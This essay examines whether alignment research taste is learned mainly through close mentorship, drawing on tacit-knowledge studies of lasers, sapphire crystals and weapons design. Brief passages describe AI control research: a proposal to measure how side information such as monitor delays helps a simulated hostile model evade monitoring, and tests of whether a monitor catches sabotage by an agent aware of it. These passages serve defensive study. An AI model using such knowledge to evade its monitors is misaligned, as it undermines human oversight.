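# Learning alignment research taste from mentors

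## Research taste and the claim that it is learned from mentors

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people checking them. Researchers test training methods, look for deception in today's models and try to predict how later ones could go wrong. The problem remains unsolved for systems far more capable than humans.

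Suppose a newcomer to this field has six months and three plausible projects to choose from. The first is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model lies. The second is to build another test of whether chatbots flatter their users. The third is to check whether a program that monitors an AI coding agent still catches sabotage once the agent knows how the monitor works. A mentor rejects the first two within a minute, because the probe would probably learn to recognise the topics of its training examples rather than lies, and nobody would act differently after another flattery test.

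Research taste is the ability to judge quickly how promising a research idea is. Many people in alignment believe it is acquired mainly by working closely with someone who already has it. The alignment researcher Adam Gleave writes in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that testing an idea can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor should sense at once how promising it is. The mentor may be wrong, but a newcomer has no quick way to check.

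### What research taste covers

Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions, above all the choice of which problem to work on. Writers differ on how much it covers. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah defines it narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, includes every ambiguous decision in a project, such as which odd result to chase, which experiment would settle a question and when to give up. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) adopts the broad definition and divides it into strategic taste, which covers the choice of problem, and tactical taste, which covers how to pursue it.

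Researchers can often tell within days that an experiment was badly designed, but they may need years to learn that a problem was badly chosen. Evidence that mentors teach people to design experiments therefore does not show that they also teach people to choose problems.

Taste also differs from technical skill, the ability to write the code, prove the theorem or run the experiment. Some of the evidence for this comes from MATS, a full-time fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks that pairs newer researchers in AI alignment, security and governance with experienced mentors. Some applicants to its summer 2026 cohort took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 of them with a composite rating of their research, technical and soft skills, and finds almost no correlation (0.03, where 1 would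 be perfect agreement). The figure probably understates the link, because most of these applicants had already passed a screen on the composite, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Still, the test was about as good as the composite at predicting which applicants mentors would rank, so it measured something that mentors value and the composite doesn't capture.

Domain knowledge is closer to taste and easier to mistake for it. Olah calls theoretical knowledge "table stakes", meaning that nobody can judge problems without it, but having it does not make anyone a good judge. In the example above, the objection to the flattery test might come from domain knowledge alone, since the mentor has seen the existing tests and a newcomer could find them in an afternoon. The objection to the probe, however, draws on a sense of how such projects tend to fail.

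Personal preference is harder to separate from research taste. A judgment of taste includes a prediction about whether work will matter or lead nowhere, so it can be wrong in a way that a preference for elegant mathematics cannot. In practice the two occur together. Olah advises researchers not to force themselves to work on problems that bore them, and hopes they come to find the important problems exciting. An experienced researcher's enthusiasm may therefore be informative about a problem, or it may only be personal preference, and an observer can't tell which from the enthusiasm alone.

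### Why problem choice is hard to learn in alignment

The first difficulty is that feedback is scarce. Because really testing an idea often takes months, Olah estimates that researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. At six months per project, a five-year doctorate provides about ten. Researchers also get feedback only on the projects they choose. The newcomer who picks the monitoring project learns how it turned out, but learns nothing about the two that were dropped unless someone else runs them.

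Even a finished project shows only whether the idea worked, not whether the result makes AI any safer. Gleave thinks ordinary doctoral training does a good job of teaching students to judge whether an idea works but does very little to teach them to judge its effect on safety, because academic rewards are mostly unrelated to real-world impact.

Alignment research has no agreed measure of success. Researchers who want to make models more capable can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that alignment researchers cannot similarly deploy a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues count steering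 research among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, makes a similar point about the field's funders, saying that nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term and that the available proxies might badly mislead.

This is less true of some problems than others. Anthropic notes that many well-understood failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards), already have public benchmarks. A researcher working on one of these learns sooner whether a method works, but the benchmark cannot show whether that failure was the right one to spend six months on.

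*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about research proposals. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. Agreement with researchers in the other pair reached 68% only when a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, and that figure is based on just 65 comparisons.

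These numbers are surprisingly low, but there are reasons not to read them as proof that taste is an illusion. Proposals from a single model may vary less in quality than human proposals do, and a researcher with six months in the field is not the senior mentor people have in mind when they praise someone's taste. The recorded discussions are more informative than the percentages. Baig and colleagues trace 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and 21% to different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty. Another 17% come from misreading and 9% from not knowing earlier work, which careful reading and a literature search would fix. The differences in expectations and weightings make up the largest share, and they are what people usually mean by taste.

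### What researchers write down

Researchers give written rationales, or arguments for why a piece of research is worth doing, in paper introductions, grant applications and blog posts. A theory of impact, also called a theory of change, is a written rationale that traces the steps from a research result to a safer outcome. MATS has its mentees write one about a month into the program, as part of a Research Plan that also sets out a threat model (an account of how an AI system could come to do harm) and the project's deliverables.

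One proposal in Baig and colleagues' study shows what such a document can do. People who test safeguards against a hostile AI model usually give the simulated attacker a description of the monitoring system. A model running inside that system would notice things the description leaves out, such as delays while the monitor runs. The proposal is to measure how much more often attacks succeed with this extra information, so that developers know how much effort to spend on hiding it. The route to impact is clear, because the measurement would help developers make better decisions about defences, which would reduce the number of successful attacks.

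A theory of impact is a case for one project, so a reader can find every step sensible and still not know whether to do the project. They may not know whether delays reveal anything useful to an attacker, or whether some other weakness matters ten times as much. Choosing a problem requires comparing the project with all the others the researcher could be doing, most of which nobody has described.

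Papers leave some things out only by custom. Olah's collection of suggestions from other researchers includes Preetum Nakkiran's advice to ask everyone about their "big picture" goals, which almost never appear in papers although they are more interesting than what does. Researchers could share these goals if asked, but a mentor who senses that the probe will fail may be unable to say where that sense comes from. Knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot, is called tacit knowledge. The extent to which better writing could help depends on how much of research taste is tacit.

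### Mentors, managers and courses

A mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises a newer one, the mentee, partly so that the mentee will later manage without supervision. People also use "mentorship" for very different arrangements. A course delivers material prepared in advance, most of which would be the same for any student. A manager's job is to get a project done. Gleave observes that industry labs often set their research agendas (lines of related problems pursued under shared assumptions) from the top down, so a research engineer there may become excellent at carrying out other people's ideas without ever having to choose which idea to pursue.

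Apprenticeship is more demanding. The student learns by doing real work beside an expert, who frequently demonstrates and corrects. In *The Apprentice Experiment*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes the ingredients as demonstration by the teacher, experimentation by the student, and feedback, ideally every day. Much mentorship falls well short of this. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentorship every other week, and considers comments on a document every three months too little. MATS tells its mentees to expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and employs separate research managers to help with planning and obstacles.

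Mentorships vary in how much choice mentees have over their projects, as well as in hours. In one MATS group for autumn 2026, which studies AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, the mentors set the project's direction. In a biosecurity group, mentees could propose almost anything if the mentor agreed. Someone who receives a direction on the first day may learn a lot about experiments but get little practice choosing problems.

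### The argument

The apprenticeship claim is that research taste passes mainly through close supervision and not through written rationale. Its supporters tend to state it in passing. Set out in full, it is an argument with four premises:

1. Researchers differ in how well they judge which alignment problems matter.
2. Written rationale leaves out much of that judgment.
3. Close supervision passes it on.
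4. No cheaper channel does so nearly as well.

Therefore the time of the people who have good judgment limits the supply of it.

Kidd writes that producing a researcher "often requires apprenticeship (including illegible knowledge transfer)" with a scarce group of mentors, which is close to the whole argument. This conclusion also matches what employers report. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS called research taste perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate, and described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others. Kidd and MATS have a stake in this conclusion, since MATS provides mentorship. The interviews are evidence of the shortage, but they cannot show that supervision creates taste.

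Either premise could be false on its own. The first requires that some researchers are right more often than others, which is hard to establish without an agreed measure of success. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study differed a lot, but that doesn't show that some were right more often. The second premise would be much weaker if papers omit things only because nobody bothered to write them down.

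The third premise is ambiguous. When the mentor rejects two projects in a minute, the newcomer is spared perhaps a year of wasted work, but can benefit from this without learning anything. Supervision passes on judgment only if the newcomer can later reject bad projects alone, and has picked up good judgment rather than the mentor's habits. Some researchers doubt that this happens. Christian Szegedy, in a comment Olah reproduces, attributes most of his research errors to the times he listened to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah sees much truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed do not get asked for advice.

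The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which supporters hold in a strong or a weak version. Wentworth separates things that a textbook or a project could also teach, but more slowly, from things for which one-on-one mentoring is "basically the only channel". The second group includes skills that a mentor does not notice using or cannot explain. For research taste, the strong version of the apprenticeship claim is that people can learn it only through supervision, and the weak version is that supervision is the fastest way to learn it.

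Gleave holds the weak version of the claim. He allows that some people learn unusually quickly alone. He also allows that in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks, experiments produce results so quickly that lacking a mentor may be only a modest disadvantage. Olah's view is also compatible with the weak version, because he treats a mentor's rating of an idea as a quick, noisy substitute for months of testing.

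Wentworth's own trial does little to decide between them. He took on one apprentice, a business school lecturer with a doctorate in operations research. He chose no outcome measures in advance and had the apprentice practise on hard problems outside alignment. He later wrote that the practice loop never properly started, and that he should have assigned problems at first and left problem choice for later.

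If the strong version is true and supervision is the only way to learn research taste, written material cannot make up for a shortage of mentors, however good it is. If the weak version is true and supervision is just the fastest way, the same conclusion holds when the difference in speed is large, but a library of candid research diaries might do half the job for a hundredth of the mentor's time. One researcher who clearly learned good problem choice from papers and failed projects would refute the strong version, while any number of them would be consistent with the weak version if they took longer. Testing the weak version means comparing how fast similar newcomers improve with and without a mentor, and a fair comparison is hard because mentors choose whom they take.

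## Why some judgment is hard to write down

The second premise of the apprenticeship claim is that written explanations leave out much of the judgment behind a choice of problem. Anyone who has read a paper and then talked to its authors will probably agree. It is harder to say why the judgment is missing and whether more writing would supply it. Philosophers and sociologists of science have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly using examples from physics.

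### Polanyi and Kuhn

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and developed it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The later book starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to explain how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, points out that the slogan could mean either that nobody can put everything they know into words at one time, or that some of what they know can never be put into words.

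Polanyi also worked out how a cyclist stays upright. A rider who tips by an angle α while moving at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody rides by this formula, and a person who memorises it will still fall off. An accurate description of a skill can therefore be useless to a learner, so a description of research taste might not teach it either.

Polanyi thought the choice of problems worked in a similar way. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he argues that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. To see a problem, he writes in *The Tacit Dimension*, is to have an "intimation" that things nobody has yet understood fit together, and the problem is good if the intimation is true (passage reproduced in Rekveld, *more Meno*). He also writes that "to learn by example is to submit to authority" (quoted in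 gcarkner, 2016). Learners pick up this ability by following someone who already has it, before they can analyse why that person's methods work.

One of Polanyi's arguments for this view is weak. It relies on the paradox in Plato's *Meno* that looking for a solution is absurd, because people who know what they are looking for have no problem to solve, and people who don't know can't expect to find it. Polanyi concluded that scientists must have tacit knowledge of what they have yet to discover. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, published online in 2022, argues that the paradox can be avoided without appealing to tacit knowledge. For example, people often know what would count as a solution before they have one, as mathematicians do when they look for a proof. Scientists may still rely on hunches, but the paradox does not show that they could never explain those hunches.

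Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, gave a more concrete account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and its 1969 postscript. Physics students learn Newton's second law as f = ma. For a falling body they write it as mg = m d²s/dt², and for a pendulum as mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt². The law contains no instructions for getting from one version to the next. Students learn to do this by working through problems until a new one looks like one they have already solved. Kuhn called these solved problems exemplars, and thought scientists learn more from them than from rules.

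This supports the second premise but doesn't necessarily show that students need a mentor, because they can work through the exemplars in a textbook and check their answers against a key. Alignment has no agreed set of solved problems. Wentworth considers the field preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers have yet to settle on a framework of problems and methods. An experienced researcher's reaction may therefore be the best substitute for an answer key that a newcomer can get.

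### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists since the early 1970s, thinks Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things (*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, 2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do although we cannot describe how. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by taking part in that society.

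Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Unstated reasons for rejecting an alignment project are usually of this kind. Suppose the mentor turns down the flattery test because two other groups have already half-finished one. The mentor could explain this in one sentence, but assumes the newcomer already knows.

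A feel for a suspicious result is closest to somatic knowledge, although Collins's examples, such as cycling and typing, are more physical. For example, when a probe appears to detect lies with 99% accuracy, an experienced researcher may feel uneasy before knowing what might be wrong. Collins thinks that science can in principle explain somatic knowledge, and a fast enough robot might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula. Similarly, someone might discover that the researcher is reacting to test questions that look too much like the training questions, and turn this into a check that anyone can run. Until then, people have to develop the feel by looking at a lot of results.

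A sense of what the field needs best matches collective knowledge. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how much imperfection is acceptable in a loaf, because that depends on what other people accept. Whether alignment needs another lie detector likewise depends on what other groups are building and what evidence developers find convincing, and both change from month to month. Collins sees no way to make collective knowledge explicit with what we know now, though he allows that a future science of society might make it possible.

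The three kinds usually occur together, and Collins points out that they feel the same to a learner, who gets all of them by spending time with someone who has them. A mentee who says "I could only have learned this from my mentor" may be right about where the knowledge came from, but probably cannot tell which kind it was. Collective knowledge doesn't obviously require a mentor. Children learn a language from everyone around them, and a newcomer might learn what the field needs from researchers who share their office but don't supervise them.

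### Lasers and sapphire crystals

The best-known evidence that scientific skill spreads through personal contact is Collins (1974), *The TEA Set*, which followed physicists trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at much higher pressure than earlier ones. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each laboratory to name others, then checked for any he had missed by surveying every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations, and found none. He interviewed members of all seven and later visited five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

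Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Many failed after the first visit and had to go back. Physicists also told Collins of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

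Much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was ordinary, so the case supports the apprenticeship claim less strongly than it first appears to. Some physicists withheld information to protect their lead over competitors. One claimed to have "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they needed very precise machining, and found them impossible to make. A British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked perfectly well. Nearly forty years later, Collins classed a lot of what the laser builders lacked as relational, which means that somebody could have written it down.

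Some of what early laser builders passed on may not have been knowledge at all. They copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without realising that its inductance mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this is a strange example of tacit knowledge, because nobody in the story knew anything about the lead. The copied laser works anyway, but a mentee who copied a mentor's choice of problems without understanding it would have a project and be no better at choosing the next one.

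*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a later study, describes what happens during a visit in more detail. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals could have a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million, but Western laboratories could not get above about 50 million. Q measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy, and a high value would make sapphire a good material for the mirrors in gravitational wave detectors. In 1998, a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow team then tried twenty ways of suspending a Russian crystal before learning that the crystal was a poor one. The Russian physicist returned in June 1999, and after another week's work the team measured a Q above 100 million.

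The visits taught the team many small things. They had been suspending the crystal from long wires, but their Russian visitor used very short silk threads, which wasted fewer attempts. The thread also needed a little grease, which he sometimes applied by running it across the bridge of his nose. The right amount was hard to describe, but the Glasgow physicists learned to judge it by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal. The most important lesson was how patient to be, which a paper could not have conveyed just by advising patience. The team used to accept a reading after several runs gave the same result, but their visitor would carry on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts.

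Collins considers five kinds of knowledge that visits can transmit. The first four are knowledge that people conceal, don't think to mention, can only point to, or don't know they have. The fifth resembles a native speaker's grasp of grammar, and people can pass it on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Collins found examples of the first four in the sapphire work but not the fifth, because the two groups already shared a broad scientific language. He also thought papers could convey more, such as how many months and failed runs a result had taken. An Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian result, so the visits may not have been strictly necessary.

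Visiting Moscow also led the Glasgow team to trust the Russian results within a few days, although they had not seen a single high reading. This trust kept them going through months of failure. Deciding when to give up is part of research taste in the broad sense. A mentor's confidence, when the mentee has reason to trust it, could be enough to help with this decision, even if the mentee never learns to make it alone.

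### Whether weapons designers could be replaced

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if nuclear weapons designers died out without training successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense. The physics would survive in textbooks, but people who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original process of invention again.

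MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) includes interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers relied on huge computer simulations, but they considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured explosive yield. They used judgment to decide when to trust the simulation and which approximations to make. One designer had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook but gave up, saying "It's too dynamic." New designers worked alongside senior ones and needed about five years to become useful. One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

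MacKenzie and Spinardi advise treating some of this with caution. Some of these designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear testing, and it suited them to say that nobody could replace their judgment. The same caution applies when senior alignment researchers say that newcomers need to learn from them.

Other countries' weapons programs are better evidence, because many of them had no experienced designers. The Soviet team set out to copy the American plutonium bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. No one from the American project joined them, and they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to design the original. A lack of tacit knowledge can explain only part of the delay, because the Soviet Union also had to build an atomic industry. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain had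 several scientists who had worked on the American bomb and still took longer than the original project.

The best evidence against the strong version of the apprenticeship claim is that all these foreign programs seem to have succeeded in their first tests. Livermore, the second American laboratory, had access to the first laboratory's documents but failed in its first two tests, partly because it had deliberately chosen a different design. Working without an experienced designer was slow and expensive, but several groups managed it. If choosing research problems is similar, a mentor saves years but isn't essential.

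### Nobody can watch a problem choice work

Choosing a problem lacks the clear test of success that all these examples have. A laser either fires or it doesn't, so laser builders knew to visit the laboratories that had working ones. The sapphire measurement is almost as clear a test, because experimental mistakes tend to lower the reading, so a high reading is a good sign of skill. The Glasgow team therefore knew when they had finally learned the technique.

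A newcomer to alignment would need to know which problems matter in order to identify the researchers who choose problems well, but relies on those researchers to learn which problems matter. Collins describes a similar difficulty, the experimenters' regress, in disputes over whether an effect is real. Normally, scientists can tell that an experimenter is competent because the experiment gives the right result. When they disagree about what the right result is, they can argue indefinitely about whose experiment was done properly.

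The analogy is also incomplete because the laser builders already knew what they wanted to build. They were learning to build something that somebody else had shown to be possible. Weapons design is a little closer to choosing research problems, since senior designers decided which ideas deserved a test. One Livermore designer said that perhaps one proposal in twenty got that far. Even there, a nuclear explosion soon showed whether the chosen design worked, though not whether any of the rejected ideas would have been better.

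With so little feedback from results, a newcomer to alignment research may depend even more on a mentor than a laser builder did. But nothing proves that a mentor can choose good problems as clearly as a working laser proves that its builder has something to teach. The laser and sapphire studies make it plausible that much of research taste is missing from papers, but they cannot show that any particular mentor has good taste.

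### Four reasons a rationale is missing

Wentworth distinguishes skills that mentoring helps people learn faster from skills that only mentoring can teach. For the first kind, a textbook has room to cover the most common mistakes, while a mentor can notice the one a mentee is making and point it out before the mentee loses a month to it. Wentworth advises mentors to explain the general pattern afterwards, so that the mentee can recognise it next time. Mentees learn the second kind mainly through demonstration. The mentor does something, and the mentee tries it and gradually improves, although neither could say exactly what changed.

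Skills that a mentor uses without noticing may be easier to write down than skills a mentor can't explain. Collins compares the unnoticed skills to habits that members of a culture take for granted until an outsider asks about them. A curious interviewer might therefore learn a good deal that a mentor has never thought to mention. Wentworth also put the point more mildly at first, calling such skills "most easily transmitted by exposure", which fits the weak version of the apprenticeship claim.

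Some philosophers doubt that know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is a form of knowing that something is true. Knowing how to ride a bicycle, for example, means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. They add that people must grasp the fact in a practical way, which reading a sentence may not provide. A mentor's judgment could therefore be factual knowledge and still be very hard to learn from a document. The Glasgow physicists learned that *this much* grease was right, which is a fact, but only someone looking at the thread can tell how much "this much" is. Collins is more impatient with the puzzle, and holds that anyone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they know how they do it.

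A mentor's reason for preferring one project to another may be unwritten because nobody has tried to state it, because stating it would take too much effort, because the mentor has no good reason, or because nobody can state it. Only the last of these explanations supports the strong version of the apprenticeship claim.

If nobody has tried to put a judgment into words, the obvious remedy is to ask a mentor to explain it. The big-picture goals that researchers leave out of papers are probably examples, as are the banister rails. Mentors may be able to explain more than they expected, or they may give up, as the weapons designer did. That failed attempt at a textbook is better evidence of a limit on what can be written down than the lack of a textbook nobody has tried to write.

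It is easy to underestimate how much effort and awkwardness discourage researchers from writing down their judgment. A researcher may be able to explain any one rejection in five minutes but not want to write up the hundred ideas they rejected last year, or to say in public that a colleague's research agenda is a dead end. Conversation is much easier, because the mentee already knows most of the background and can ask about the rest. This is a good argument for the weak version of the claim. It also suggests that mentors would lose much of their advantage if someone else did the writing.

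Sometimes a mentor may have no good reason for a judgment. They may like a project out of habit, or because a similar one went well before, and call this intuition. From the outside, this looks the same as tacit knowledge. The possibility is hard to dismiss because the experienced researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed about proposals barely more often than chance. A mentor's inability to explain a choice is not evidence that the choice is good; such evidence would have to come from a record of choices that turned out well.

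A learner may not need a mentor to acquire a judgment, even if nobody can put it into words. Many people learn to ride a bicycle without expert help, because every mistake immediately causes a wobble or a fall. The strong version also requires that people could not develop research taste through practice alone. Feedback is scarce in alignment, so learning through practice alone is very slow at best.

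## How working beside a mentor could teach problem choice

Finished projects give a researcher very little feedback on problem choice, so a mentor might help simply by providing more. Neel Nanda compares doing research alone to slow reinforcement learning, in which a model takes a series of actions and then receives a reward that doesn't show which of them earned it. He compares a mentor's verdicts to the labelled examples used in supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog".

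Suppose a newcomer spends six months on a lie-detecting probe and it doesn't work. The problem may have been a bad choice, but the newcomer may also have written poor code, given up too early or had bad luck. A mentor who says in the first week that the probe will learn to detect topics rather than lies gives feedback specifically on the choice of problem, and explains the reason. The mentor can also give feedback on ideas that nobody ever pursues.

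The comparison also suggests that a mentor's quick verdict should save far more time in choosing a project than in designing an experiment. Nanda expects people to learn experiment design fairly quickly from their own mistakes.

### Predicting the mentor's answer

Nanda advises mentees to predict a mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking a question. If the prediction is wrong, they can ask what the mentor knew or noticed that the mentee missed. He then has them repeat the mentor's argument in their own words and ask what they have left out. Nanda considers this paraphrasing one of his most effective ways of learning from people, because it often exposes a misunderstanding.

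With the probe, for example, a mentee might predict that the mentor will approve because detecting lies is important. The mentor says no, because the lies in the training set are about different subjects from the true statements. The mentee paraphrases this as "probes can't detect lies". The mentor corrects this, explaining that a probe trained on true and false statements about the same subjects might be worth trying. Without the paraphrase, the mentee would have kept the mistaken belief and used it to reject a better project. The mentee has to make the prediction before hearing the mentor's answer, ideally in writing, because anyone who hears a good reason can easily believe they would have thought of it.

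Predicting a mentor's judgments could give a mentee much more feedback on problem choice than finishing projects would. To use invented numbers, a researcher who finishes two projects a year gets two verdicts on problem choice, while a mentee who predicts five of the mentor's judgments a week for 40 weeks gets 200. At three minutes each, these would take ten hours of the mentor's time over the year. The mentee could also measure their progress, which nobody can do from two projects. If they matched the mentor on 60 of the first 100 ideas and 75 of the last 100, luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

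However, the 200 verdicts are evidence of the mentor's opinion, and only the two projects show how research turned out. A mentee who learned to predict the mentor perfectly would choose problems as well as the mentor does, but would also repeat the mentor's mistakes. The verdicts also overlap, so if the mentor rejects twenty probes for the same reason, the mentee has learned only one lesson. Nanda advises researchers to record predictions about their own projects as well, and to ask afterwards whether luck, execution or judgment explains the result. Over several years, such a record might reveal some of the mentor's mistakes.

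Predicting a mentor's verdicts probably teaches some parts of research taste better than others. Nanda divides taste into intuition, knowledge of how things work, a picture of what the field needs, and conviction. He expects intuition to grow slowly through repeated examples. He thinks people can learn much of the knowledge and the wider picture from papers and conversations, and that conviction is more a matter of personality. In his experience, people usually become confident long before they become right, and mentees who are too attached to a flawed idea often benefit from watching it fail. A mentor who blocks every bad project may therefore save the mentee time but deprive them of a useful lesson.

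Nanda's advice comes from his own research and mentoring. To test it, someone would need to compare mentees who made predictions with similar mentees who asked the same questions without predicting the answers.

### Making the mentor's thinking visible

A mentor who gives a verdict and a reason still leaves out most of the thinking in between. *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Allan Collins, Brown and Newman, 1987) addresses the same problem in schools. A tailor's apprentice can watch the master sew, and both of them can see a crooked seam. But pupils cannot watch a teacher think through a mathematics problem, and the teacher cannot see where a pupil's reasoning goes wrong. In cognitive apprenticeship, the teacher and pupils therefore both think aloud.

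Collins and colleagues took one of their examples from Alan Schoenfeld, who taught mathematical problem solving to university students. He asked students to bring difficult problems to class and tried to solve one in front of them, and they sometimes watched him flounder. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a version of the work that the American Federation of Teachers published for schoolteachers in 1991, reproduces one of his demonstrations. The problem is to find how the roots of two polynomials, P and Q, are related when the polynomials have the same coefficients in opposite orders. The roots are the values of x that make each polynomial equal zero.

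Schoenfeld tries the general formula for quadratics, finds nothing he can use, and then picks examples that are easy to factor. The roots of x² + 5x + 6 are −2 and −3, and the roots of 6x² + 5x + 1 are their reciprocals, −1/2 and −1/3. When another example also gives reciprocals, he guesses that the pattern always holds. The proof is that if r is a root of P, and n is the highest power of x, then Q(1/r) = P(r)/rⁿ = 0, so 1/r is a root of Q. He finishes with what he calls a postmortem, reviewing the decisions that led him to the solution, such as giving up on the general formula and trying easier cases.

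A research paper gives readers the result without the search that led to it. In problem choice, that search includes the projects the researcher considered and dropped. A mentor could let a mentee watch the search by working through a list of unfamiliar ideas aloud, including ones that look promising for ten minutes and then turn out not to work.

The AFT version describes six teaching methods, and a research mentor could adapt all of them to problem choice:

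| Method | What a teacher does | What a research mentor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Performs the task while thinking aloud | Reads ten project ideas for the first time in front of the mentee and reacts to each |
| Coaching | Watches the student work and offers hints and corrections | Listens while the mentee ranks the ideas, and interrupts when the reasoning goes wrong |
| Scaffolding | Does the parts the student cannot do yet, then gradually stops | Offers three sound projects to choose from, and later only a general area |
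| Articulation | Gets the student to explain their reasoning | Asks why a project deserves six months before giving an opinion |
| Reflection | Helps the student compare their approach with an expert's | Ranks the same ideas separately, then discusses the differences |
| Exploration | Sets a broad goal and lets the student find a problem within it | Asks the mentee to come back with a problem of their own |

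Exploration is the only one of these methods in which the learner decides what to work on. It comes last, after the teacher has withdrawn most other help, and the AFT version warns that students don't automatically know how to explore a subject productively. A mentor might use every other method in the table very well and still give the mentee no practice in choosing a problem.

A mentor's own work can also get in the way of teaching, because a mentor with a paper due in a month has a strong incentive to give the mentee whatever tasks the paper needs. Collins and colleagues think traditional apprenticeship wastes a lot of time because learners practise whatever tasks the job requires. They would have teachers choose tasks for what the student can learn from them, and slowly increase the difficulty.

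The evidence for cognitive apprenticeship is encouraging but comes from skills quite different from choosing research problems. In one reading program, the teacher and pupils took turns asking questions about a text, summarising it and predicting what would come next, and the teacher gradually did less. In a pilot study, poor readers improved from 15% to 85% on comprehension tests after about twenty sessions, and still scored 60% six months later. In another program, pupils who learned to plan essays with cue cards spent ten times as long planning. These results make it plausible that people can learn a kind of thinking they don't normally get to see. But a comprehension test has right answers, and Schoenfeld's students knew that somebody had chosen their problems because they were worth solving.

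Thinking aloud also helps only with thoughts that a mentor can put into words. Collins and colleagues believe that there are other ways to learn besides apprenticeship. They write that active readers learn "things that apprenticeship can never teach", although few people become active readers without help. Their view is closer to the weak version of the apprenticeship claim than to the strong one.

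### Doing small parts of the real work

Collins and colleagues based much of their account of traditional apprenticeship on the work of the anthropologist Jean Lave, who drew a different conclusion from it. In *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* (1996), Lave describes the tailors she studied in Monrovia, Liberia, between 1973 and 1978. About 250 masters and apprentices worked in a poor area of the city, mostly making cheap ready-made trousers. She saw a lot of learning but not much teaching.

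*Situated Learning* (1991), which Lave wrote with Etienne Wenger and which *Stories from "Situated Learning"* quotes at length, explains that the apprentices started with hats and children's underwear and worked up to formal suits. They learned the steps for each garment in reverse order, first attaching buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewing the pieces together, and finally cutting the cloth. Apprentices who had sewn the pieces could see why the cutter had shaped them that way, and they were less likely to make a serious mistake.

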